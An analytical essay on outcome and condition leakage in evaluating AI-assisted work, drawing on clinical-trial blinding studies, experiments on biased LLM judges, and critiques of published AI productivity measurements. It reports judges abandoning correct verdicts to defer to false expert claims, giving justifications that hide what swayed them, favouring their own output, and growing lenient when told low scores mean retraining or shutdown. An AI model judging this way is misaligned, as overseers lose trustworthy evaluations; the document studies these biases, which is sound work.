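Subjectivity could account for the mixed estimate of Page and colleagues, because an assessor has little influence over a recorded date of death, and a study that mixes deaths with pain scores will dilute any bias. It doesn't explain the MetaBLIND result, since all 397 of those trials had subjective outcomes. Support for the explanation is also weak among the trials with two assessors. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a ratio of 0.55 where outcomes were clearly subjective and 0.93 where they were moderately so, but the association with subjectivity was not statistically significant (P = 0.27).

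The difference in design probably matters more. Trials with blinded assessors differ from those without in other ways, and in MetaBLIND they had three times the odds of properly concealing the next patient's treatment from the staff who enrolled patients. That difference can't explain the null result, though, because poor concealment tends to exaggerate effects and so should have made the effects in unblinded trials look larger.

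*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) suggests several reasons why comparing blinded and unblinded trials could miss a real bias. Researchers may be more likely to blind assessors when they see a danger of bias, so the unblinded trials may be the ones where bias could do the least harm. Some blinded assessors work out who received the treatment. Reviewers can also misclassify a trial if its published report doesn't say who was blinded.

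*Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined 125 trials from four leading medical journals in which at least some of the people involved knew the treatment and someone had to assess the main result. Only 26 per cent reported using blinded assessors, and 51 per cent didn't report whether assessors were blinded. To fill such gaps in their own analysis, Moustgaard and colleagues wrote to some trial authors, which reduced the share of trials with unclear status to 6 per cent. They still had to infer many classifications from phrases in the papers, and too few trials had a definite status for them to repeat the analysis on those alone, as they had planned.

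A trial that scores each patient twice avoids these problems, because blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcome. However, such trials may be unrepresentative, because few trials use two sets of assessors and some investigators may have done so because they already suspected a bias. In four of the 21 trials, the published paper was mainly about the comparison between assessors, but the results of those four did not differ significantly from the rest.

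Pitre and colleagues combined 47 studies that made comparisons either within trials or between trials. For binary results, the comparisons within trials gave a ratio of 0.86 for unblinded assessors, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.92. They rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, by which they mean that the bias is probably real. Comparisons between trials gave 0.82, which they rated as low certainty because of weak methods and a wide interval. The only estimate that adjusted for other features of the trials was 1.04, with very low certainty. They also write that blinding has larger effects in studies within trials than in studies between trials, but their pooled figures for binary results don't show this, since 0.86 is slightly closer to 1 than 0.82.

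An average bias of about 0.86 would fit most of the evidence, since it lies inside the interval around the original 0.64 and at the edge of the one from MetaBLIND. With that bias, unblinded assessors would see 46 failures per 100 patients given a worthless treatment, instead of 50. That error is much smaller than under the original estimate, where they would see 39, and it would be easy to miss when comparing different trials. It would still matter where real effects are modest, as they are for most medical treatments. The average may also combine trials whose assessors had no preference with trials whose assessors strongly wanted the treatment to work. Hróbjartsson and colleagues expect the bias in the second group to be considerably larger than their average, so they advise against using the average to correct an unblinded trial.

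### Scoring reports and code

Most judgements of written work, such as whether a market report is persuasive, are like the more subjective outcomes in medical trials. Some results, such as whether code passes a fixed set of tests, are closer to a count of deaths, because an evaluator's opinion of AI can't change them. These results hardly need blinding, but subjective judgements badly need it. A study can include both, but it should not treat the objective results as evidence that the subjective judgements are unbiased.

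The trials are evidence about condition leakage, which is the editors' problem. The experiments on hindsight and outcome bias are a closer match for the company's problem, outcome leakage, and their results are more consistent than those of the trials.

Clinical trials are a better guide to whether judges of AI-assisted work will be biased than to the direction of that bias. Investigators in a trial usually hope that the new treatment works, so the error usually favours it. Editors don't share a common hope about AI, so the average shift in their scores could depend on who is on the panel. The retinitis trials suggest that researchers should ask judges what they expect before predicting the direction of the bias.

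Editors are easier to blind than clinicians, because sending a finished report to an editor who has never met its author takes much less effort than finding a second clinician to examine every patient. A physician who treats a patient can hardly avoid knowing the treatment. Kahan and colleagues found blinded assessment in only 24 per cent of trials where physicians or carers did the assessing, compared with 71 per cent where the assessor had no other involvement with the patients. Trials of psychological therapy can't disguise the treatment from the patient, yet of the 52 reviewed in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, all 18 that relied on an assessor's ratings reported blinding the assessors, though five didn't explain how.

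## Do language-model judges change their verdicts when told things they should not know?

Experiments on people usually compare different groups, because nobody can unlearn an outcome and score the same plan afresh. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless someone puts it in the prompt, so researchers can give it the same text twice, change one sentence about the text, and compare the verdicts. Verdicts vary somewhat from call to call, so a careful experiment repeats each version. A consistent difference must then come from the changed sentence, and it directly measures k or s for that model and material.

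### Knowing how things turned out

Jhang ran an experiment much like Fischhoff's, using 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. In some calls, a model estimated how likely a consequence was. In others, Jhang told the model that the consequence had happened, instructed it to set this aside, and asked what it would have predicted from the situation alone.

Fischhoff's participants raised their estimates by about 20 percentage points after learning the outcome. The four model configurations in Jhang's main test (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two reasoning settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash) all gave a consequence a slightly lower probability when they knew it had happened. The average drop was about 2 points for Gemini on its low reasoning setting and 4 points on its high one.

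When told to ignore the outcome, the models therefore showed no ordinary hindsight bias, but their estimates were lower than those they gave without knowing it. The instruction doesn't fully explain the drop. When Jhang removed it and kept the rest of the question, estimates rose by 3.9 points for Claude but only 0.9 points for Gemini on its high setting, which would still leave Gemini about 3 points below its blind estimates. The wording may have contributed, since the blind question asked for a forecast and the other asked for a reconstruction of one. Memory of the public test items may also have mattered. Jhang doesn't settle on a cause.

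A downward shift can hide a real benefit of planning in the software company's study, because k is negative if the judge marks down the plans of projects that it knows succeeded. However, both Gemini shifts were smaller than the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest, and predicting everyday events is very different from scoring a plan. Other tasks may produce the more familiar hindsight bias. Jhang cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who reported shifts consistent with hindsight when models compared clinical timelines.

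The recorded outcomes of other cases can have a much larger effect. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, asked models to decide refund and insurance requests under written policies, with three similar past cases in the prompt. One customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its online mode. The customer had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only below two hours and left other requests to discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six tries when the past cases ended in "deny", and in six of six when the researchers changed only those three decisions to "approve".

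On 65 requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones, the same change raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Haiku 5.5 shifted by 30.9 points on separate requests under invented policies. All of these requests were close calls for DeepSeek, because the researchers kept only those it had both approved and denied in four tries without past cases. Close calls are the easiest to sway, but Luna's approval rate still shifted by about 27 points on the 45 requests it had decided the same way all six times. The past cases were also near-copies of the request being judged. In another run with DeepSeek, such near-copies moved approval by 43 points, while near-copies of a different request under the same policy moved it by only 9.

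An official who follows precedent isn't necessarily biased. But the prompt told the models to apply the written criteria, and both sets of past decisions were based on the same facts, so at least one set must have been wrong.

The facts of the past cases affected verdicts even when no decisions were recorded. DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often after reading three cases that deserved approval than after reading three that deserved refusal, perhaps because the request looked weak beside the strong cases. Human annotators judged 40 of the requests, and the drop was about the same for those they would have approved as for those they would have refused, so it doesn't look like a correction towards the right answer. If a judge scores several of the company's plans at a time, a run of good plans could similarly lower the next one's score, even if nobody disclosed an outcome.

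### Earlier verdicts in the prompt

An earlier score for the same work is closer to what a judge sees in a two-stage review. In their experiment with randomly drawn scores, Kapetanovic and colleagues used texts that GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but not exceptional. The scores were all below the pass mark of 4.0 and were unrelated to the texts, so a judge had no good reason to use them.

Four of the eight models lowered their ratings by more than 0.4 standard deviations, which exceeds the 0.3 that could produce a false finding in the company's 200 logs. Llama 3.2 3B (0.71) and GPT-4.1 (0.67) shifted most, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly shifted. The comparison with the logs is rough because the researchers had screened the texts for similar quality, and the same shift in points equals more standard deviations when scores are close together. The effect averaged about 0.3 points for summaries,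 creative writing and factual answers but only 0.05 for code reviews.

The presence of an earlier score may matter more than its value. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also listed an attempt number and an earlier score. The result was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Deleting the scores from the company's files might therefore not be enough if the files still include a note that the session has already failed a review.

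In a two-stage review, the first model would flag mostly failed sessions, so the second judge's shift would mainly affect those sessions and act as k.

Judges that can check the facts themselves can still be swayed by a false claim about an expert's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested four judges that could run code, query databases and open files: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers took each judge's majority verdict over three runs, then ran it three more times with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. They used automatic checks to determine whether the AI agent under evaluation had completed each task. Across five sets of tasks, the false claim overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts.

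The two Claude judges reversed themselves more often in runs where they had investigated for longer. This may be partly because harder tasks need more investigation and leave more doubt. A panel of models compared the runs with and without the expert's claim. According to the panel, in 67 per cent of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75 per cent of Opus's, the judge reached the right conclusion and then sided with the expert anyway, so most of these errors didn't come from missing evidence.

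The wording and source of the claim also mattered. Sonnet shifted more when told that a fault existed than when asked to check for it, and more when the assertion came from a domain expert than from an earlier LLM judge. In four of the five task sets, claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than claims of success did. Even a reviewer's remark that began "I only skimmed this" reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

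Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because a judge that was right by a narrow margin may change its verdict on another run, and taking the majority of three runs reduces this but does not eliminate it. The evidence probably also had some influence on whether the judges accepted a claim. The claim always contradicted the first verdict, so it was true whenever that verdict was wrong, and Sonnet accepted 30 per cent of the true claims and 18 per cent of the false ones. However, this difference could also have arisen because the wrong verdicts were less firm to begin with.

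### Labels of date and source

A label that states only where a text came from can change a judge's verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, showed six judges 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of stories. They added a sentence dating one text in each pair to 2025 and the other to 1950, then swapped the dates. GPT-4o chose a given answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the recent date. For stories, the shift ranged from 9 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 with Claude 3 Haiku. A date is hardly a reason to prefer one story over another, though an old date could be a sensible reason to distrust a factual explanation.

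Source labels are more relevant to the forty market reports. *The Silent Judge* took pairs of stories written by people and labelled one story in each pair "human" and the other "LLM". Swapping the labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 22. Averaged over both arrangements, GPT-4o chose the story labelled "human" in 58 per cent of comparisons and Gemini did so in 61 per cent. Both figures would have been 50 per cent if the labels had had no effect.

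For the Reddit answers, the same swap moved choices by only 4 and 6 points. With 100 pairs, a net change of four verdicts wouldn't be statistically significant even if all four had moved in the same direction. Swapping the label "expert" with "unknown" had a clearer effect, moving GPT-4o's choices by 18 points.

These judges are old, and newer ones may respond differently. If newer judges behave the same way, a judge that sees which market reports had AI help will tend to mark those reports down, and s will be negative.

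### What the verdict will be used for

The prompt may also describe the consequences of the verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges (Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek R1) classify 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. Three of the four versions of the prompt each included one sentence about the consequences for the model that wrote the response. In one version, low scores would lead to its retraining. In another, low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, and in the third, high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

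The largest reported shift came from DeepSeek R1 on subtly or ambiguously harmful responses. The share it called unsafe fell from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent when the prompt mentioned release to millions of users. The researchers had expected this mention to make judges stricter. Most other shifts were a few percentage points, and those for openly harmful responses went in both directions.

Gupta and colleagues counted 58 of their 72 comparisons as lenient and calculated that chance would very rarely produce so many. This overstates the evidence because the count includes comparisons in which nothing changed, and because each baseline was used in three comparisons, so one unusually strict baseline could make all three look lenient. The results for ambiguous responses are more convincing, since on HarmBench, one of the three sets of material, all three judges became more lenient towards these responses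 under all three sentences.

Telling the judge something that applies to every item tends to shift the scores of both groups. It could still create a false difference between them if one group contained more borderline work, since borderline responses shifted most. A company that tells its judge that the scores will decide whether staff keep their AI assistant takes this risk for no benefit.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

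The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore what it shouldn't use. Kapetanovic and colleagues warned GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. They also tried a prompt that required it to analyze each criterion separately before scoring. One test used a single summary with earlier scores attached. Another used 219 business messages that people had sorted into three classes of compliance, with a wrong class attached as the earlier verdict.

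| Prompt | Score of the summary, without and with the earlier verdict | Accuracy on the messages, without and with the earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 and 3.82 | 76.3% and 68.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 and 3.83 | 68.0% and 62.6% |
| Warning | 4.50 and 4.04 | 74.4% and 74.4% |

On the summary, step-by-step reasoning increased the shift from 0.43 to 0.63 points. With the warning, the shift was 0.46. The rating still fell whenever there was an earlier score, but the size of the fall no longer depended on how low that score was. On the messages, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy, though this estimate is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

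The warning was less successful with another 222 messages, all of which an earlier model had misclassified. When GPT-4.1 saw the earlier model's class, the share of these mistakes it corrected fell from 29.7 to 22.5 per cent with the warning and from 21.6 to 11.3 per cent without it.

The warning also raised the summary's rating by a quarter of a point when there was no earlier score to ignore, so the company would have to use the same prompt for every log.

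The results for judges with tools are somewhat better. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, the best of four remedies was one line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. This cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18 to 5 per cent. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a true claim corrected, from 30 to 12 per cent. That loss matters to someone who wants the most accurate verdict on whether a task is complete, but not to the company, which doesn't want the outcome to influence the planning score even when the judge is told the true outcome. The researchers wrote the line knowing what kind of false claim the judge would face, so a general warning would probably do less well.

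### Why the judge's reasons don't reveal the problem

The company trusted its judge partly because every score came with a justification, but in the label experiments the justifications gave almost no sign that the labels had affected the verdicts. According to *The Silent Judge*, neither model mentioned a label in any justification. When the dates on the Reddit answers were swapped, at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts changed, yet it explained its choices by qualities of the text such as clarity and completeness.

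Marioriyad and colleagues found a few exceptions. On the Reddit answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46 per cent of its justifications and Qwen3 235B in 57 per cent, but the date still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. On stories, the models mentioned the date in 0 and 5 per cent of their justifications, and it shifted their choices by about 30 points.

The answer format may partly explain why the judges' reasons didn't mention what they had been told. The template in *The Silent Judge* put the choice before the reason, and a language model writes its answer in order, so the reason can't have contributed to the choice. As with the company's plans, the model can also cite a real merit in whichever text it has chosen.

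A judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict may still not reveal what influenced the verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 wrote before its verdicts for words about retraining, shutdown, release or the stakes in general, and found none in 4,560 cases. Most of the verdicts didn't change, so in those cases there was no influence to report, but the search also found nothing in the cases where the verdict did change. A keyword search can miss indirect references, and they searched the reasoning of only one model.

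The judges' stated reasons are more informative when the leaked information is itself a verdict. In the refund case, DeepSeek justified its approval by citing "similar past cases", and the Claude judges often stated the correct conclusion before deferring to the expert. Reading justifications can therefore expose some leaks, but a justification that doesn't mention the outcome is weak evidence that the outcome had no effect. The researchers could detect the shifts in these experiments only because they had a second verdict on the same text without the cue.

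### A preference for familiar output

Removing labels doesn't make a text anonymous to a model that wrote it or writes in a similar way. A judge that favours its own output shows what researchers call self-preference. The preference may extend to related models, such as one trained on text the judge generated. Li and colleagues named this preference leakage in 2025, and Kapetanovic and colleagues list it among the known biases of LLM judges. If the forty analysts' assistant and the judge were versions of the same model, the assisted reports could gain an advantage even with every label removed.

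In the experiment with the false expert claims, Sonnet abandoned fewer correct verdicts than Opus on two sets of tasks, both of which Sonnet itself had carried out. The researchers consider this consistent with self-preference, though Sonnet may also have found its own work easier to check.

A working paper on hiring tools by Jiannan Xu and colleagues suggests that the effect can be large. The Irish Times' *The signs are AI prefers AI-written CVs* reports that the researchers simulated hiring for 24 jobs and found that candidates who used the same language model as the recruiter were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written CVs. If a tool shortlisted 20 of every 100 human-written CVs, it would shortlist 25 to 32 of every 100 written with its own model. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accountancy. Telling the models to ignore a CV's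 origin and combining several models could more than halve the bias. The paper is still under revision, so the figures may change.

A model might favour its own CVs because it recognises something familiar in them, or because they are better. The measured bias therefore depends on how well the researchers matched the two kinds of CV for quality. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard had a similar difficulty when it tried out an AI agent on applications for an IT job. The agent favoured glossy applications that the firm's staff found too good to be true and suspected were AI-written. But the job required skill with AI, so the agent may have treated signs of AI use as evidence of that skill.

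Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show that a judge's inability to recognise correct answers can look like self-preference. Several earlier studies measured how often a judge model voted for its own answer on questions where another model had given a better one. But a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the correct solution, and it would then vote for many wrong answers no matter who had written them.

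To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and had the judge compare it with the same better answer as before. If the judge is as likely to vote for the other model's inferior answer as for its own, its error has nothing to do with authorship. Only the extra probability it gives its own answer counts as self-preference.

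On a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 65.4 per cent. This was 23.3 points above the control, so about a third of the apparent bias remained. On mathematics problems, the figure for Llama 3.2 3B was 30.6 per cent, which was 5.1 points below the control, so the model was slightly less likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for those of others. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was clearest in some of the larger models and in tasks such as translation and following instructions.

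The control may remove too much. If some of the substitute answers came from models in the judge's family, the judge may have favoured those as well, and subtracting them would hide a preference for the whole family. For subjective tasks, the researchers also relied on other models to decide which answer was better. The control changes only the explanation of the error, since a judge that gives inferior answers a probability of 65 per cent judges those questions poorly whether or not it prefers its own work.

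For the market reports, the more important limit is that the substitute answers came from other models, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge prefers a model's prose to a person's. That is the comparison between assisted and unassisted reports. Xu's figures suggest that a familiar style can help a text, while the source-label experiments suggest that the label "LLM" can harm it. If both effects occurred together, they would partly cancel out, so removing only the label could make the judge more biased towards the reports written with AI.

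## Do published measurements of AI's contribution to work let the judge see the result?

Researchers who plant a misleading label in an experiment know what the judge should have ignored, but readers of a published measurement have to work out from the description of the method whether the judge could see the result. For each measurement, it helps to ask who judged, what the judge could see, what the researchers claimed, and what check they made.

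### Expertise and success from one transcript

Anthropic's study of expertise covers about 400,000 sessions in which people used its coding tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked it to verify, and which of them tended to correct the other. Another classifier read the full transcript and decided whether the user had succeeded. For "verified success", Anthropic also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit that matched the work.

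Sessions with users rated as novices reached verified success 15 per cent of the time and at least partial success 77 per cent of the time. For users rated intermediate or higher, the rates were 28 to 33 per cent and 91 to 92 per cent. These rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation group.

Both ratings therefore came from the same transcript, and in the main text Anthropic describes no step that hid the ending from the expertise rater. A rater that has read a failed session to the end may find the user's directions vaguer than it would have without seeing the failure.

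A small number of such misratings might be enough to produce the published gap. Suppose expertise makes no difference and 90 per cent of all sessions at least partly succeed. Out of 1,100 sessions, 100 have a novice user, and 90 of those succeed. The other 1,000 include 100 failures. If the rater has seen how those 100 failed sessions ended and calls 17 of their users novices, the novice group grows to 117 sessions with 90 successes, a rate of 77 per cent. The rate for everyone else becomes 900 out of 983, or 92 per cent. The difference between these two rates matches the published gap.

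The share of novices in this example is invented, and with more novices the rater would have to misjudge more sessions. Explaining the gap in verified success would also require a larger leak. If the true rate were 28 per cent for everyone, the rater would have to misclassify as novices 87 of the 720 non-novices without verified success. The arithmetic shows only that the published figures can't rule out a leak of this kind.

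The two ratings also share some evidence, even if the rater ignores how sessions end. A user who asks Claude to run the tests may look more expert, and if the tests pass, that is a hard sign of success. Shared evidence can also move the ratings in opposite directions, because correcting Claude can raise the expertise rating while pushing back on its output counts as a sign of failure.

Anthropic checked some labels against telemetry, which the software records automatically. Of the sessions the model classified as creating or modifying code, more than 90 per cent showed code changes. This is a good check on the type of work, but it can't show whether a user's expertise rating depended on how the session ended. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions. If the reference model read the same endings, both could have the same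 bias and still agree.

Anthropic calls the findings preliminary and notes that it can't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards. It also says that its controls only partly address explanations other than expertise. Yet it makes a causal claim, that in its data "success is determined by how well a person understands the problem". The data support only the weaker claim that sessions in which the user appears to know the subject tend to end better. That could still help a company decide which users to offer training.

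Seeing how a session ended is less likely to bias the same study's comparison of occupations. Claude inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names, project context and vocabulary, many of which exist before the outcome is known. People in software-related occupations reached verified success in about 30 per cent of sessions and everyone else in about 26 per cent. Anthropic points out a different problem, that managers may be more likely to confirm in the chat that they got what they wanted.

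### Better next steps than the human's

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compares the judgement of its models with that of its researchers. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

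Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview, a newer model, won 64 per cent. The judge, unlike the models proposing a step, could see how the session ended. Anthropic doesn't say whether it told the judge which suggestion was the human's. A judge that can read the rest of the session could usually tell anyway, because the session continues with the human's step.

The outcome also affected which cases were sampled. A researcher's step counts as a detour because of what happened afterwards, so in all 129 moments the human was known to have had room for improvement. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the result "isn't a like-for-like comparison between model and human judgement". It presents the human's choice as a yardstick for comparing models over time.

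As a check on the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time, so it didn't simply favour whatever a Claude model had written. But the check can't separate good judgement from hindsight, because a judge that marked steps up or down according to how they turned out would also favour the models in the first set and the humans in the second. Anthropic could have tested for this by having a judge compare the same pairs without seeing how the sessions ended.

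The two figures also suggest how much the choice of cases matters. In a set containing only detours like those in the first sample and strong moves like those in the second, the model would win half the comparisons if about 68 per cent of the moments were detours. With a smaller share of detours, the human would win more often. Real sessions also contain many moments that are neither, and Anthropic doesn't report how common each kind is.

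Seeing how a session ended can help the judge compare suggestions. In a debugging session, for example, the ending may reveal what caused the crash, so the judge can tell which suggestion pointed towards the cause. Otherwise it might prefer whichever sounded more sensible. However, the session shows only what happened after the human's step. Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge has to imagine its result, without the unexpected delays a real investigation can have. A judge that knows the cause can also easily reward a lucky guess.

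The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than the 64 per cent itself. Every model was compared with the same human choices, so a judge that underrated those choices equally each time would raise all the models' scores without necessarily creating a trend. If the two results were independent, the 13-point difference would be about 2.1 times its standard error, and comparing the models moment by moment might be more precise. The judge could still account for part of the trend if newer models' suggestions were closer to its own style. Anthropic doesn't identify which Claude model was the judge.

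In another measurement from the same article, the judge should see how the session ended because it is scoring whether the session succeeded. A Claude judge counted a session as successful if the coding agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

This measure depends on users noticing mistakes, and a user who stops reading the code will also stop correcting it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect less checking, although the models have also improved on outside tests.

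### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the models used internal work records, including Slack messages. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

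This judge has to rate the AI's involvement, so that involvement can't be hidden from it. The risk is that the AI's part appears larger than it was, either in the records or in the judge's rating. Wilmers and colleagues describe agents taking part in the company's Slack conversations, so agents probably wrote some of the records. An agent that reports every step in detail could appear to have led a task that a person had worked out beforehand without writing anything down.

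Simple arithmetic suggests that the rise in the share of work rated AI-led is harder to attribute to a generous judge than the level is. Suppose the ratings reflect an underlying degree of automation that is normally distributed, and that work above some threshold counts as AI-led. For the share to rise from 1 to 26 per cent, the distribution must then shift by about 1.7 standard deviations. If the judge had only become more generous by 0.4 standard deviations, a large shift by the standards of the experiments on LLM judges, the share would have risen from 1 to under 3 per cent. Taking the same 0.4 off the August ratings would reduce 26 per cent to about 15. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that Claude's role grew a great deal, but not that it leads a quarter of the work.

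Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, partly so they can monitor the index. Their ratings of a sample of tasks would be a more useful check than another model's ratings.

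The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the work while people wait just as long for computing time, or it could lead work that nobody would have done otherwise.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The most common way to find out how much faster people work with AI is to ask them. The worker is then the judge, and knows whether AI helped and how the work turned out, and often chose to use AI. The worker also has to estimate how long the same task would have taken without AI, which nobody observed. Self-reports therefore have both outcome leakage and condition leakage, and the formula for a false effect applies to both.

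METR compared such impressions with measured times in a trial that ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers described the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*), and on average they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

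That is evidence that people's reports of their own speed can be seriously wrong, but it isn't evidence about today's AI tools. Even when the result was new, METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude from it that AI tools in general weren't capable or useful.

METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The follow-up again randomised tasks, more than 800 in all. A minus sign in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

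| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Bowley objects to posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18 per cent boost. METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up by early 2026, and that the true effect is larger than its estimates.

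The main reason is that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said in surveys that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. If AI halves the time for four of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six, it saves 20 per cent of the total time, but a developer who holds back those four tasks will appear to save nothing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work.

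*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. In a reanalysis of the data, tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially were 12 per cent faster with AI, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. The developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI, so knowing the condition or the outcome couldn't have influenced the predictions. They seem to have had some idea of which tasks would benefit, although the earlier trial showed that developers could be badly wrong about the size of the benefit.

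Other problems arose after METR had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. Some developers also reported that code quality or the amount of testing differed between the two conditions, so the times being compared weren't always for equivalent work.

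METR's measurement wasn't blind either, because the developers recorded their own times and knew whether they were using AI. A recorded time usually depends less on opinion than an estimate of how long a task would have taken. But several developers said they worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had to decide how much of that time to count toward the task.

### Four times as productive?

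The argument about self-reports became more important in 2026, when Anthropic began to cite them as evidence of how fast AI research was accelerating. In March it polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

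Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. It noted that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the exact definition in the question, and cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate the benefit. It still found the overall claim plausible because it agreed with other observations, including an eightfold increase since 2024 in the code a typical engineer merged per day. But that increase is weak confirmation, since Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

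Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the figure as it appeared in the model's system card, Anthropic's published account of its abilities and risks. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, complained that the public couldn't tell what the question had been or how seriously Anthropic took the answers. The author guessed, with low confidence, that AI was worth about as much to the company as having its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, 1.55 times as fast.

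Much of the disagreement may be about what "four times" means. Redwood distinguishes this general speed-up from the time it would take to repeat last week's work without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The gain is enormous if measured by the time needed to repeat the work. But Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so without Claude the company wouldn't have spent four years of an engineer's time on it.

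Bias alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 4 and 1.55. METR's developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but felt about 21 per cent faster, so they overstated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by the same factor, their estimate of 4 would fall to about 2.7. There is no reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, but the calculation suggests that more careful estimates would not remove the difference unless everyone also used the same definition.

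METR (2026) concluded that the results of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the framing and granularity of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it doesn't assess the Mythos poll.

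Redwood would like to see surveys of employees who understand the different definitions and have thought about them in detail, even if they aren't a representative sample. Such surveys would reduce confusion about the question, but the respondents still wouldn't be blind, and people who have thought hard about AI progress may have firm expectations about the answer.

### Counting output and bringing in outsiders

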